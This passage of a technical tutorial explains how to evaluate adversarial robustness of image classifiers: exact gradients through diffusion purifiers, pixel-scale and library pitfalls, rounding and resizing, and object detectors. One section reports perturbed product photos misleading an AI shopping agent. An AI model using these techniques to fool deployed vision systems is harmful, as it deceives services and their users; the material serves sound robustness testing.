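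Randomness multiplies the attack time, because EOT needs several noise draws for every attack step. A PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step purifies each image 2,000 times. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 GPU. At that rate, the forward passes alone would take 2.3 hours per image.

### Four ways to get the gradient

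**Identity BPDA** skips the purifier on the backward pass, so it stores only the classifier's activations. Each draw requires one run of the purifier and one classifier gradient. The gradient error is large if the purifier changes much of the image.

**The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used to test DiffPure, treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. The gradient of the loss follows a second differential equation, which a solver can integrate backwards from the final image, reconstructing the earlier images along the way. Those images don't have to be stored, so memory use stays constant however many steps there are. The backward pass takes about as long as a second denoising run with a gradient computed at each step.

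The error comes from applying a continuous equation to a purifier that takes finite steps. Suppose one step replaces a pixel value $x$ with $x - x^2/2$. At 0.8, the output is 0.48 and the true derivative is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A simple adjoint solver starts from the output, so it calculates 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 instead. With two half-size steps, the true derivative is 0.41 and the solver's is 0.51, so the error shrinks with the step size.

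**A surrogate process** is a shorter version of the purifier that fits in memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, considered direct backpropagation through DiffPure impossible, so they differentiated a surrogate. For GDMP, a related purifier with four rounds of 36 denoising steps, their surrogate used six steps per round, which reduces the number of network evaluations to store from 144 to 24. The surrogate's exact gradient only approximates the gradient of the defence.

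**Activation checkpointing** gives the exact gradient by repeating some of the work. If $D$ is one denoising step and $z_t$ its noise, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \left(\frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image and the noise at each step. They then work backwards, rerunning one step at a time with its saved noise, computing the derivative, and discarding the activations. They must reuse the noise because new noise would give the derivative of a different run.

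| Method | GPU memory | Time per draw | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity BPDA | classifier only | one forward run of the purifier | ignores the purifier's effect on the gradient |
| Adjoint | constant | a second, backward run | from treating finite steps as continuous |
| Surrogate process | grows with the shorter step count | less than full backpropagation | from the missing steps |
| Checkpointing | about one step's activations | about twice ordinary backpropagation | rounding only |

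Du and colleagues measured the doubling in computation time on the energy-based purifier, not on a diffusion model. They report that their checkpointed gradients matched ordinary ones to about one part in a million. They also describe memory use as constant, although the saved images and noise still accumulate outside the GPU. For 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, these take up only about 2.5 megabytes.

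### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ epsilon of 8/255 and one type of classifier. Du and colleagues ran their own attacks on 510 images with 100 steps and 20 noise draws per step, and scored each result over 50 purifications. DiffAttack, a 2023 attack by Kang, Song and Li, changes the loss as well as the gradient. APGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

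| Gradient | Attack | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity BPDA | PGD | 100 | 86.08% |
| Adjoint, as first reported | APGD | not given | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, rescored | APGD | 100 | 61.57% |
| DiffAttack, as first reported | APGD | not given | 46.88% |
| Exact | APGD | 100 | 42.75% |
| Exact | PGD | 100 | 41.76% |

BPDA and exact PGD differ only in the gradient, which accounts for the gap of more than 44 percentage points between them. The advantage over DiffAttack is less certain, at 19 points if the rescored figure is right but only four if DiffAttack's original figure is right.

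On ImageNet, with an epsilon of 4/255, Nie and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of 40.93% with a ResNet-50 and 44.39% with a wider network. An attack using exact gradients, 50 steps and 20 draws reduced these to 22% and 34%. The second result is less certain, because the test used 100 images and its margin of error is about nine points. But these images were easier to classify. Accuracy on unattacked, purified images was 77% and 81%, compared with 67.79% and 71.16% in the original tests. The drop in robust accuracy therefore understates the attack's effect.

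Exact gradients were available before 2026. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) credit another group with using checkpointing on DiffPure in 2023. They considered the evaluations up to then insufficient and stressed the need for enough attack steps and noise samples. DiffBreak, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, then tested purifiers by majority vote over several purified copies. Wang and colleagues list its gradient method as a surrogate process, while Du and colleagues group it with work that uses checkpointing. According to Wang and colleagues, it also limits the perturbation by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, instead of an ℓ∞ epsilon. Its results therefore can't be placed in the table above.

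The largest drop that Du and colleagues report is for the energy-based purifier, from 54.90% under BPDA to 6.08% with exact gradients (CIFAR-10, 8/255, 20 draws), but the two figures come from different models. Each step of this purifier already follows a gradient, so computing exact gradients through it requires a second derivative. If the network is piecewise linear, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the exact gradient is the same as the one from identity BPDA. Du and colleagues trained a new version with smooth activations, which scored 49.80% under BPDA with 20 draws and 6.08% with exact gradients. That drop is still very large, but it doesn't show how robust the original is.

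### Scoring a random defence

Even with the right gradient, an evaluator has to decide when a random defence has failed. Suppose an attack tests the model after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error. An image that the model gets wrong only 3% of the time has a 95% chance of counting as a success for the attack. Du and colleagues found this kind of problem in the scoring of DiffAttack. They saved its final images, purified them again many times, and got the higher figure in the table.

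Scoring over many purifications also makes the result more stable. In three attacks on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images (epsilon 8/255, 20 draws), robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per image and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

Averaging over repeated runs strengthens whichever answer is more common. If single runs are right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 51 runs is right about 93% of the time, but if they are right 40% of the time, this falls to about 7%. Averaging can therefore raise or lower a defence's accuracy under attack. Going from one purification to 50 lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76% under the exact ℓ∞ attack, but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% under an ℓ2 attack with an epsilon of 0.5 and the same steps and draws.

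### A missing second derivative in CLIPure

A single software setting can also hide the weaknesses of a purifier that follows a gradient. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors and classifies an image by matching it to phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The method purifies the image's vector in ten steps and leaves the pixels unchanged. One variant, CLIPure-Cos, pushes the vector towards that of a blank phrase. The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model of such vectors. The paper reports up to 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an epsilon of 8/255, compared with a previous best of 71.7%.

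Each step has the form $z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\, g(z_t)$, where $g$ is itself a gradient, so its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I + \eta H(z_t)$$

with $H$ a matrix of second derivatives. PyTorch records the calculation needed for $H$ only if the user sets `create_graph=True`. Zhang and colleagues explain in a later correction that they had left it off, so the attack ran without errors but with the wrong gradient.

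The missing $H$ is probably only part of the explanation. If only $H$ had been missing, the identity matrix $I$ would have remained and the attack would have amounted to identity BPDA, which later proved highly effective. Zhang and colleagues also say that backpropagation stopped at the purified vector, which suggests that the direct path from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$ was broken too.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced CLIPure-Cos's accuracy to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 at the same epsilon. Under the same attack, CLIPure-Diff still averaged about 59% over 13 datasets, which Zhang and colleagues at first took as confirmation that the defence worked. BPDA then reduced CLIPure-Diff's accuracy to 0.1%.

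The correction leaves several claims in doubt. One table still gives CLIPure-Diff 94.6% under BPDA with 20 draws, and the closing summary still calls it robust. The comparison with two adversarially trained versions of CLIP also looks wrong. One of them, FARE, has a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 77.7% in one table but 95.51% in the Square Attack test. Its scores in that test are almost the same as undefended CLIP's, so the test may not have used the defended model.

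CLIPure-Diff had earlier seemed more robust at an epsilon of 4/255 than at 2/255 on a dataset of car photographs. This was a sign of the error, but Zhang and colleagues attributed it to random sampling.

### Exact gradients on web pages

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers on a different kind of input. An AI agent looks at a shop page with five product photos and has to choose the product it was asked for. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change. Against the purifiers, the attack used exact gradients with checkpointing, and against JPEG it used BPDA. It ran for 60 steps, with two noise draws per step for the purifiers. These are the shares of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly:

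| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker using its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Two-step purifier | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Four-step purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Four-step purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' figures in the last column as upper limits on robustness, and their checks support this caution. On 20 pages, they extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% for the four-step purifier and from 95.0% to 80.0% for the two-step one. Sixty steps had therefore been too few for the two-step purifier. The starting accuracies were far above those in the main test, so the check mostly covered cases where the attack was failing.

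A second check for gradient masking varied epsilon on ten pages. The four-step purifier kept 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The two-step purifier fell from 80% to 35% over the same range. These drops show that the gradients carry useful information, but ten pages are too few to interpret the flat results at small epsilons or to rule out a weaker form of masking.

### Fixed noise and shortened attacks

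Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the attacker knows the noise in advance. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) argue that a purifier should also withstand an attacker who knows the random numbers it will use. The defence is then deterministic, so the attack needs no averaging and the test takes less compute. Du and colleagues instead evaluate the average prediction over many random runs.

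Let $c(x+\delta, \omega)$ be 1 if the model is right about the perturbed image with noise $\omega$, and 0 otherwise. The two tests then measure the two sides of

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\min_\delta c(x+\delta, \omega)\big] \;\leq\; \min_\delta \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[c(x+\delta, \omega)\big]$$

On the left, the attacker sees the noise before choosing a perturbation, while on the right, one perturbation has to work for all noise. Suppose two noise draws are equally likely, and each has one perturbation that fools the model under that draw only. Accuracy is then 0% if the attacker knows the draw and 50% if they don't.

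Hoang and colleagues call the result of the known-noise test a reliable lower bound. The inequality supports this only if the attack finds the worst perturbation, which PGD can't guarantee. The test also favours their purifier, which uses fixed noise by design and so is no weaker when the attacker knows the noise. They concede that the setting may be less practical.

If a service draws new noise after each image arrives, the attacker cannot know it, so the average is the fairer measure. If the software uses a fixed random seed, the attacker may be able to learn the noise, so the stricter test is realistic. Even an attacker who doesn't know the noise can benefit from resubmitting an image, because one that fools the model one time in ten has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once in 20 attempts.

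When a shortened attack fails, the steps missing from its surrogate process may be the reason, so the failure is weak evidence of robustness. An adversarial example made this way is still as valid as any other if it fools the full defence. Du and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation needs exact gradients, but exact gradients don't always give the strongest attack. In the last section's example with 50 rounds of JPEG, differentiating through a single round worked far better than differentiating through all of them. An evaluator who has enough compute for both attacks should run both and count an image as robust only if neither succeeds.

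Some newer purifiers avoid much of the problem by taking fewer steps. Nguyen and colleagues use 29 steps on ImageNet, which take 1.08 seconds and make full backpropagation feasible. They claim 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an epsilon of 4/255. Lin and colleagues found that their four-step purifier performed about as well as the 200-step original against attackers unaware of the defence, and that a single purification took 1.05 seconds instead of 45.57. For an attack with 60 steps and two draws per step, the forward passes would take about two minutes per page with the four-step version and about an hour and a half with the original.

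## Pixel scales and the size of a perturbation

Even an exact gradient gives only the direction in which to change each pixel. The size of the change depends on epsilon and the step size, which are both set on a particular pixel scale. Image software uses several scales, and an attack that uses the wrong one usually finishes without an error. The model then looks far more or far less robust than it is, depending on the mistake.

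### Converting between scales

An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a change of 1 is one grey level. Most software divides these values by 255, which gives the 0–1 scale. Many networks also expect standardisation, which subtracts a mean $m_c$ from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation $s_c$:

$$z_c = \frac{x_c - m_c}{s_c}$$

Here $x_c$ is the pixel value on the 0–1 scale. Subtracting the mean shifts the original and perturbed pixels equally and leaves their difference unchanged, so only the division changes epsilon and the step size. The limits of the valid range are pixel values, so both the subtraction and the division apply to them.

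| Quantity | 0–255 | 0–1 | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | $p$ | $x = p/255$ | $(x - m_c)/s_c$ |
| Valid range | 0 to 255 | 0 to 1 | $-m_c/s_c$ to $(1 - m_c)/s_c$ |
| ℓ∞ epsilon | 8 | 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 | $8/(255\,s_c)$ |
| Step size | 2 | 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 | $2/(255\,s_c)$ |

With the means and standard deviations that most ImageNet models use, an epsilon of 8/255 becomes a different number in each channel:

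| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Black | White | 8/255 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 | 0.137 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 | 0.140 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 | 0.139 |

An ℓ2 epsilon is 255 times larger on the 0–255 scale, so 0.5 becomes 127.5. No single number reproduces it on standardised pixels, because each channel has its own divisor $s_c$. The attacker has to multiply each channel's change by $s_c$ before measuring the length of the whole perturbation. An ℓ0 limit needs no conversion, since it only counts the values that changed.

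*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) mentions networks with other input scales, from −1 to 1 and from −3 to 3. On a scale from −1 to 1, an epsilon of 8/255 allows a change of only four grey levels, because the range is twice as wide. Some older models subtract a mean from 0–255 values without dividing, so their pixels run from roughly −120 to 140 and the right epsilon is 8.

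### Standardise inside the model and attack outside it

The simplest way to avoid these conversions is to make standardisation the first layer of the model. If $f$ is the network, the attacker wraps it as

$$F(x) = f\left(\frac{x - m}{s}\right)$$

and attacks $F$ with pixels between 0 and 1. The software differentiates through the subtraction and division like any other step. Epsilon is then one number, the valid range is the same for every channel, and the attack's output is an ordinary picture that needs only multiplying by 255 before saving. Two models with different means and standard deviations also face exactly the same limit, which a fair comparison requires.

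In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) treat the conversion from the 0–255 scale as part of the network so that they can describe every attack in grey levels.

An attack can work correctly on standardised pixels if epsilon, the step size and the valid range are set separately for each channel. This adds more values that could be set wrongly, but ℓ∞ attacks give the same result as on unstandardised pixels, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a gradient.

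### Common errors and which way they mislead

| Error | What happens | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon of 8/255 on standardised red | allows 1.8 grey levels instead of 8 | robustness |
| Epsilon of 0.03 on 0–255 pixels | allows 0.03 grey levels | robustness |
| Epsilon converted to the standardised scale, step size not | ten steps of 2/255 cover 4.6 of the 8 grey levels | robustness |
| Epsilon of 8 on 0–1 pixels | allows any image at all | attack success |
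| Standardised pixels clipped to 0–1 | clipping itself damages the image | attack success |
| No clipping | pixels take values that no image file can hold | attack success |

Errors that make a model look robust are more dangerous, because the evaluator sees the result they hoped for. If epsilon is far too small, the attack changes almost nothing and robust accuracy stays close to ordinary accuracy. On standardised pixels, however, the attack still has almost a quarter of its intended strength, so robust accuracy falls by a plausible amount and the error is easy to miss.

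Clipping standardised pixels to 0–1 has the opposite effect. On the standardised red scale, 0 and 1 correspond to original values of 0.485 and 0.714, so clipping forces every red value into that range. A black pixel rises by 124 grey levels and a white one falls by 73, which is far beyond any usual epsilon. The model may well misclassify the result, but because of the clipping, not the gradient. Running the attack with epsilon set to zero exposes this mistake, because accuracy should then be the same as without an attack, but the clipping changes it.

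Double standardisation occurs when the data loader standardises the images and the model does so again. A red value of 0.5 becomes 0.07 the first time and −1.83 the second, which normally represents almost black. Red values then span −11.4 to 7.7 instead of −2.1 to 2.2. Accuracy falls before any attack begins, so low accuracy under attack is weak evidence that the attack works. An epsilon of 8/255 applied between the two steps also lets each pixel value change by only 1.8 grey levels in the original image, which weakens the attack. Because the first effect lowers the measured accuracy and the second raises it, the final figure can look reasonable by accident.

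Without standardisation, the network receives values between 0 and 1 instead of the −2.1 to 2.2 range it was trained on. These inputs are equivalent to images with very low contrast, which the network may still classify fairly well, so the mistake is easier to miss than double standardisation. It also weakens the attack, because 8/255 again corresponds to only 1.8 grey levels on the scale used in training.

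Channel order causes a similar problem. OpenCV, a common image library, loads the blue channel first, while most PyTorch models take red first. Swapping the two hardly affects epsilon, since the standard deviations used to normalize them differ by less than 2%. But the network then applies its red filters to the blue channel, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The gradient is still correct for the model as it runs. If the program restores the usual order only when it saves the picture, the model gives a different result on the file than on the array.

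A much smaller discrepancy comes from how people write epsilon. An 8-bit image has 256 levels but only 255 steps between them, so eight grey levels are 8/255, or 0.03137. The value 8/256 allows 7.97 grey levels, and 0.031, which Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding, allows 7.91. For an attack on unrounded numbers, the difference is about 1% and should rarely matter. If the image is saved in whole grey levels, 8/255 allows a change of 8 and the other two values allow only 7, because rounding a change of 7.9 to the nearest level gives 8, which is over their limit.

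### What each library assumes

Attack libraries differ in where they get the valid range.

| Library | Valid range | Default epsilon | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | set on the model, as numbers or arrays | depends on the attack | depends on the attack |
| Foolbox | read from the model's bounds | none in the attack's settings | a fraction of epsilon |
| CleverHans | set on each attack | 0.3 for FGSM | set separately |
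| Torchattacks | always 0–1 | 8/255 | usually 2/255 |
| AutoAttack | always 0–1 | 0.3 | adjusts itself |

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts a separate range, mean and divisor for each channel, so it can handle pixels on any of the scales above. Its `preprocessing` setting, which standardises images inside the model wrapper, must use the same scale as the images. For pixels between 0 and 255, the red channel needs a mean of 123.7 and a divisor of 58.4. Using 0.485 and 0.229, which are meant for pixels between 0 and 1, would give the network red values of up to 1,111.

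CleverHans' *attacks module*, which documents an older version of the library for TensorFlow, gives different defaults to different attacks. Its FGSM doesn't clip unless the user sets limits, while its version of Carlini and Wagner's attack clips to 0–1. If a user passes both attacks images on the 0–255 scale and keeps the other defaults, FGSM moves each pixel by 0.3 of a grey level and probably fails. Carlini and Wagner's attack returns values between 0 and 1, which is an almost black picture on this scale, and probably counts as a success. The same model would then look robust to FGSM and defenceless against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

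Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, requires images between 0 and 1 for every attack. This leaves less to configure, but the user must put any standardisation inside the model or undo it before the attack. Its default epsilon of 8/255 is about a tenth of the 0.3 in CleverHans. An epsilon of 0.3 is common for handwritten digits, but it lets each pixel change by up to 76 grey levels, which badly degrades a photograph. Testing one model with Torchattacks' defaults and another with CleverHans' would therefore subject them to very different attacks.

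Foolbox sets the PGD step size as a fraction of epsilon, so converting epsilon also converts the step. Its ℓ∞ version takes 40 steps of one thirtieth of epsilon, enough to travel 1.33 times epsilon in a straight line. In Torchattacks, the step stays at 2/255 when the user changes epsilon. Ten such steps cover 20/255, which is enough for an epsilon of 8/255 but too little to reach the limit from the original image if epsilon is 32/255. Croce and Hein list a poorly chosen step size among the causes of failed attacks, so the version of PGD in AutoAttack sets the step size automatically.

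Reading the range from the model doesn't rule out mistakes either. One Foolbox attack targets models that convert each pixel to black or white, and its documentation gives the default threshold as half the width of the valid range. For pixels between 0 and 1, that is the midpoint, 0.5, but for pixels between −1 and 1 it is 1, which is the upper limit rather than the midpoint, 0.

### Keeping pixels in range

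For ℓ∞ attacks, clipping to the valid range is simple and exact. Each pixel has its own interval, from $\max(0, x_i - \epsilon)$ to $\min(1, x_i + \epsilon)$, and the attack moves any value outside the interval to its nearest end. A white pixel can only get darker, so a step that would brighten it leaves it unchanged. The unused change could not have gone to another pixel, because $\epsilon$ limits each pixel separately.

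Under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, all pixels share one budget, so whatever clipping removes from one pixel could have gone to another. Foolbox offers two versions of its random-noise attacks, one that fixes the ℓ2 size of the perturbation before clipping and one that fixes it afterwards. FGSM in CleverHans has an option to ignore the gradient of any pixel that is already at its limit and would move further out, which leaves more of the ℓ2 step for the other pixels.

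#### The tanh change of variable

Some attacks minimise the size of the perturbation instead of working within a fixed epsilon. The earliest used a solver that lets limits on pixel values be set directly, and Papernot and colleagues describe the attack as a search for the closest image in the 0–1 range with the target label. Most modern optimisers, such as Adam, don't enforce limits themselves, and clipping inside the objective leaves pixels stuck once they pass a limit.

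Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel with a function of a new variable $w_i$:

$$x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can change $w_i$ freely. For a range from $a$ to $b$, the attacker stretches the formula to $a + (b-a)\,x_i$. The cost shows in the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = 2x_i(1 - x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

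The factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.008 for a pixel one grey level below white. For exact black or white, $w_i$ would have to be infinite, so implementations first shift those pixel values slightly towards grey. The factor is still small there, so plain gradient descent would barely change the darkest and brightest pixels, which make up most of an image of a handwritten digit. Adam largely avoids this by rescaling the step for each variable.

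#### Why an ℓ1 budget needs a joint projection

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. Attacks under an ℓ1 limit tend to change a few pixels by a lot, so they reach the limits of the valid range far more often than ℓ∞ attacks do. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an ℓ1 epsilon of 12 for CIFAR-10, where the usual ℓ2 epsilon is 0.5. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation that uses the whole budget must change at least 12 values.

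At each step, two earlier versions of PGD projected the image onto the ℓ1 limit as if pixels could take any value, then clipped it to 0–1. The result always satisfies both limits, but the perturbation can be much smaller than the ℓ1 limit allows.

In a two-pixel example, the image is (0.9, 0.5), the ℓ1 epsilon is 0.3, and a gradient step lands on (1.5, 0.8). The proposed changes are 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 0.9. The ordinary projection subtracts the same amount from each change to bring the total down to 0.3. Here that amount is also 0.3, so the changes become 0.3 and 0, and the image becomes (1.2, 0.5). Clipping then gives (1.0, 0.5), so the final perturbation is 0.1, a third of what epsilon allows, and the second pixel is unchanged.

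The exact projection considers both limits together:

1. For each pixel, it finds the room left between the original value and the edge of the range. The first pixel has room for 0.1 and the second for 0.5.
2. It subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from every proposed change, replaces negative results with zero, and limits each change to the room available.
3. It uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which the total is within epsilon.

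Here $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first value would change by 0.5 but reaches its limit of 1.0 after 0.1, and the second changes by 0.2. The image becomes (1.0, 0.7), which uses the full allowed change of 0.3. Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection takes essentially no more computation than the ordinary one, and that the shortcut never gives a point further from the original image than the exact projection. An attack that uses the shortcut effectively cannot reach part of the allowed set.

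The valid range also changes the best direction for a step. Ignoring the range, the steepest ℓ1 step puts the entire budget into the single pixel value with the largest derivative, so an epsilon of 12 would move that value by 12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best step within the range moves the most sensitive values to their limits, one after another, until the budget runs out. If pixel values are random, each can move by 0.5 on average, so an epsilon of 12 should change about 24 values, and Croce and Hein calculate a slightly higher number.

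Changing so few of 3,072 values at a time would be slow, so their attack begins by changing a fifth of them and narrows the selection as it proceeds. On two CIFAR-10 models and 1,000 test images, the exact projection strengthened almost every attack they tried. It helped the two older attacks slightly and their own greatly, so the projection alone doesn't explain why earlier ℓ1 attacks were weak. They conclude that previous work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness.

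### Saving the result as an image

A finished attack is normally an array of 32-bit numbers. To upload it as an ordinary picture, the attacker has to round every value to a whole grey level. (This is rounding after the attack, in contrast to a model that rounds its own input.)

Whether a perturbation survives rounding to whole grey levels depends on the size of the image. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 2.3 grey levels. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by only 0.33 grey levels, so rounding restores the original image.

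Real ℓ2 perturbations don't change every value by the same amount. If the changes follow a normal distribution with the same overall size, about 13% of the values move by more than half a grey level and round to a full one, while the rest round to zero. The rounded perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 0.55, which exceeds the limit of 0.5, but it keeps only about three-quarters of its effect on a linear score.

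Bonnet and colleagues analyse how rounding to whole grey levels affects random perturbations of ImageNet pictures. Rounding shrinks perturbations with a root-mean-square change below about 0.28 grey levels, and probably removes very small ones entirely. FGSM instead changes every pixel by the same amount, so rounding removes an epsilon below half a grey level, raises one between a half and one to a full grey level, and leaves a whole number of grey levels unchanged.

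Of 25 papers on adversarial examples from major computer vision conferences in 2019, 88% produced arrays that were not valid images. The pixel values in the printed examples were rounded for publication, so it is uncertain whether those pictures would fool the models.

Bonnet and colleagues then tested four attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, looking for the smallest successful perturbation of each. Against an ordinary ResNet-18, rounding to the nearest level ruined all four attacks. This was partly because the perturbations were small, but also because a search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, leaving no margin for later changes. Against an adversarially trained network, some perturbations measured 7 to 10 grey levels, far too large for rounding to erase, yet most of the pictures shown with such perturbations still returned to the correct class after rounding.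 An attack that uses its full epsilon usually has some margin, so rounding should matter much less in a standard test at 8/255.

#### Choosing which way to round

The attacker can avoid most of the damage from rounding by choosing whether to round each pixel up or down. Carlini and Wagner first round to the nearest level and, if the image is no longer adversarial, change one value at a time until it is again. This search never failed in their experiments, and they report success rates only for valid images.

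Bonnet and colleagues decide all the pixels together with one extra gradient. For a change of $u_i$ grey levels, the options are the whole numbers just below and just above it. Their method picks the rounding error $q_i$ that minimises

$$(u_i + q_i)^2 + \lambda\, g_i\, q_i$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the correct class's lead over the wrong one. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second keeps the image misclassified. With $\lambda = 0$, every pixel rounds towards its original value. With a very large $\lambda$, only the gradient matters. A change of 0.3, for example, rounds up to 1 only if raising the pixel reduces the correct class's lead and $\lambda |g_i|$ is at least 1. A binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that works, and it never needed more than 18 runs of the network per image.

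This almost completely restored the attacks on ResNet-18. It even improved FGSM by ten percentage points at a root-mean-square change of 0.4 grey levels, probably because the extra gradient acts as a second attack step. Rounding after every step seems to work less well. The DDN attack does this, and it did worse than PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack followed by one careful rounding, with the same number of gradients.

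Later work varies the same idea. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to decide whether a value rounds up or down. In work on steganography (hiding messages in images), Bonnet and colleagues replace the size of the change with an estimate of how easily a detector would flag it. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022), in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, add control over the largest change to any pixel and extend the method to JPEG files. They report that rounding adds no distortion, so resisting an attack only after ordinary rounding adds very little robustness.

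#### Do evaluations need valid images?

Bonnet and colleagues think that attacks should produce real images. An attacker may have a full copy of the model, but fooling a social network still requires uploading a file. They criticise a 2017 competition that let attackers supply any 32-bit numbers, and ask why an attacker who could do that would have to keep the values between 0 and 1. They point out that a defender could block most published attacks by rejecting any input whose pixel values aren't whole grey levels.

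Claims about attacking a deployed service clearly require attacks rounded to valid pixel values. For measuring a model's robustness, unrounded attacks are easier to justify. Every image file within epsilon of the original is also a valid array within epsilon, so a model with no adversarial arrays has no adversarial files. The unrounded test can somewhat understate a model's robustness to files, but that error is acceptable to a defender. The test becomes misleading if epsilon is below half a grey level, because then the only file within an ℓ∞ limit is the original image.

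Anyone who needs a file should save the image in a lossless format such as PNG, reload it, and measure the prediction and the perturbation on the reloaded image. This catches two further mistakes. Converting an array to 8-bit integers in NumPy drops the decimals instead of rounding, so an increase of 0.9 grey levels disappears, while a decrease of 0.1 becomes a full level. Without clipping, a value of 256 can also wrap round to 0 and turn a white pixel black.

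### Resizing after the attack

Resizing can undo an attack even if the image is saved without loss. A common procedure for ImageNet models resizes each picture so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224. If the attacker perturbs the 224 by 224 result, saves it and submits it, the service repeats the procedure. It enlarges the picture to 256 by 256 and discards the outer 23%, along with that part of the perturbation. The network receives the rest slightly magnified, with each value a blend of neighbouring values.

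Blending pixels weakens a perturbation because neighbouring changes often have opposite signs. If a service halves an image's size by averaging blocks of four pixels, changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 grey levels average to zero, while +8, +8, +8 and −8 average to +4. With random signs, the typical change falls from 8 to 4. A perturbation that changes all four pixels by the same amount keeps its full strength, but nothing in an attack on the small image favours such a perturbation at a different size.

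As Bonnet and colleagues note, resizing happens inside the classifier, and the attacker can only change the image before it is resized. The attacker can therefore treat resizing like standardisation and make it part of the model under attack. Ordinary resizing is linear, because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones with weights that depend only on the two sizes. If the matrix $R$ holds these weights and $g$ is the gradient at the small image, the gradient at the original is $R^{\top} g$. In the example with blocks of four, each original pixel receives a quarter of the gradient of the pixel it helps form, so all four gradients have the same sign and FGSM moves the four pixels in the same direction.

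The attacker has to use the same resizing method as the service. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block, so when it halves an image's width and height, three-quarters of the original pixels have a gradient of zero. Methods with the same name can also differ. When a photograph is shrunk greatly, the bilinear method in the Python imaging library Pillow averages over a wide area for each output pixel, while OpenCV's uses only the four nearest pixels.

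Resizing also affects what epsilon means. Copying each pixel into a two-by-two block doubles the perturbation's ℓ2 norm but leaves its ℓ∞ norm unchanged. The same ℓ∞ epsilon can therefore be used across image sizes, but an ℓ2 epsilon is meaningful only if the image size is stated. An attacker who doesn't know which size the service uses can average the gradient over several likely sizes, as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing.

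## Where gradients flow in an object detector

A classifier with 1,000 classes returns 1,000 scores for every image, while an object detector returns a list whose length depends on the image. Each entry in the list has a class, a score and a box given by four coordinates. A street scene might produce twenty entries and an empty sky none, and an attack cannot compute a gradient from an entry that is not in the list.

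The network inside a detector has an output of fixed size. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a large set of candidates. Each candidate has a box, a probability for every class and an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. A score threshold then removes weak candidates, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes those that overlap a stronger one, leaving the final list.

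### Two-stage, one-stage and transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. The version in torchvision, PyTorch's computer vision library, works as follows, with the default settings from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.detection.faster_rcnn*:

1. A backbone network turns the image into feature maps.
2. A region proposal network starts from anchors, which are reference boxes at fixed positions. It gives each anchor an objectness score and an adjustment to its box.
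3. The highest-scoring boxes go through NMS, and up to 1,000 of them continue as proposals.
4. A second network looks at the features inside each proposal and predicts class scores and a refined box for each class.
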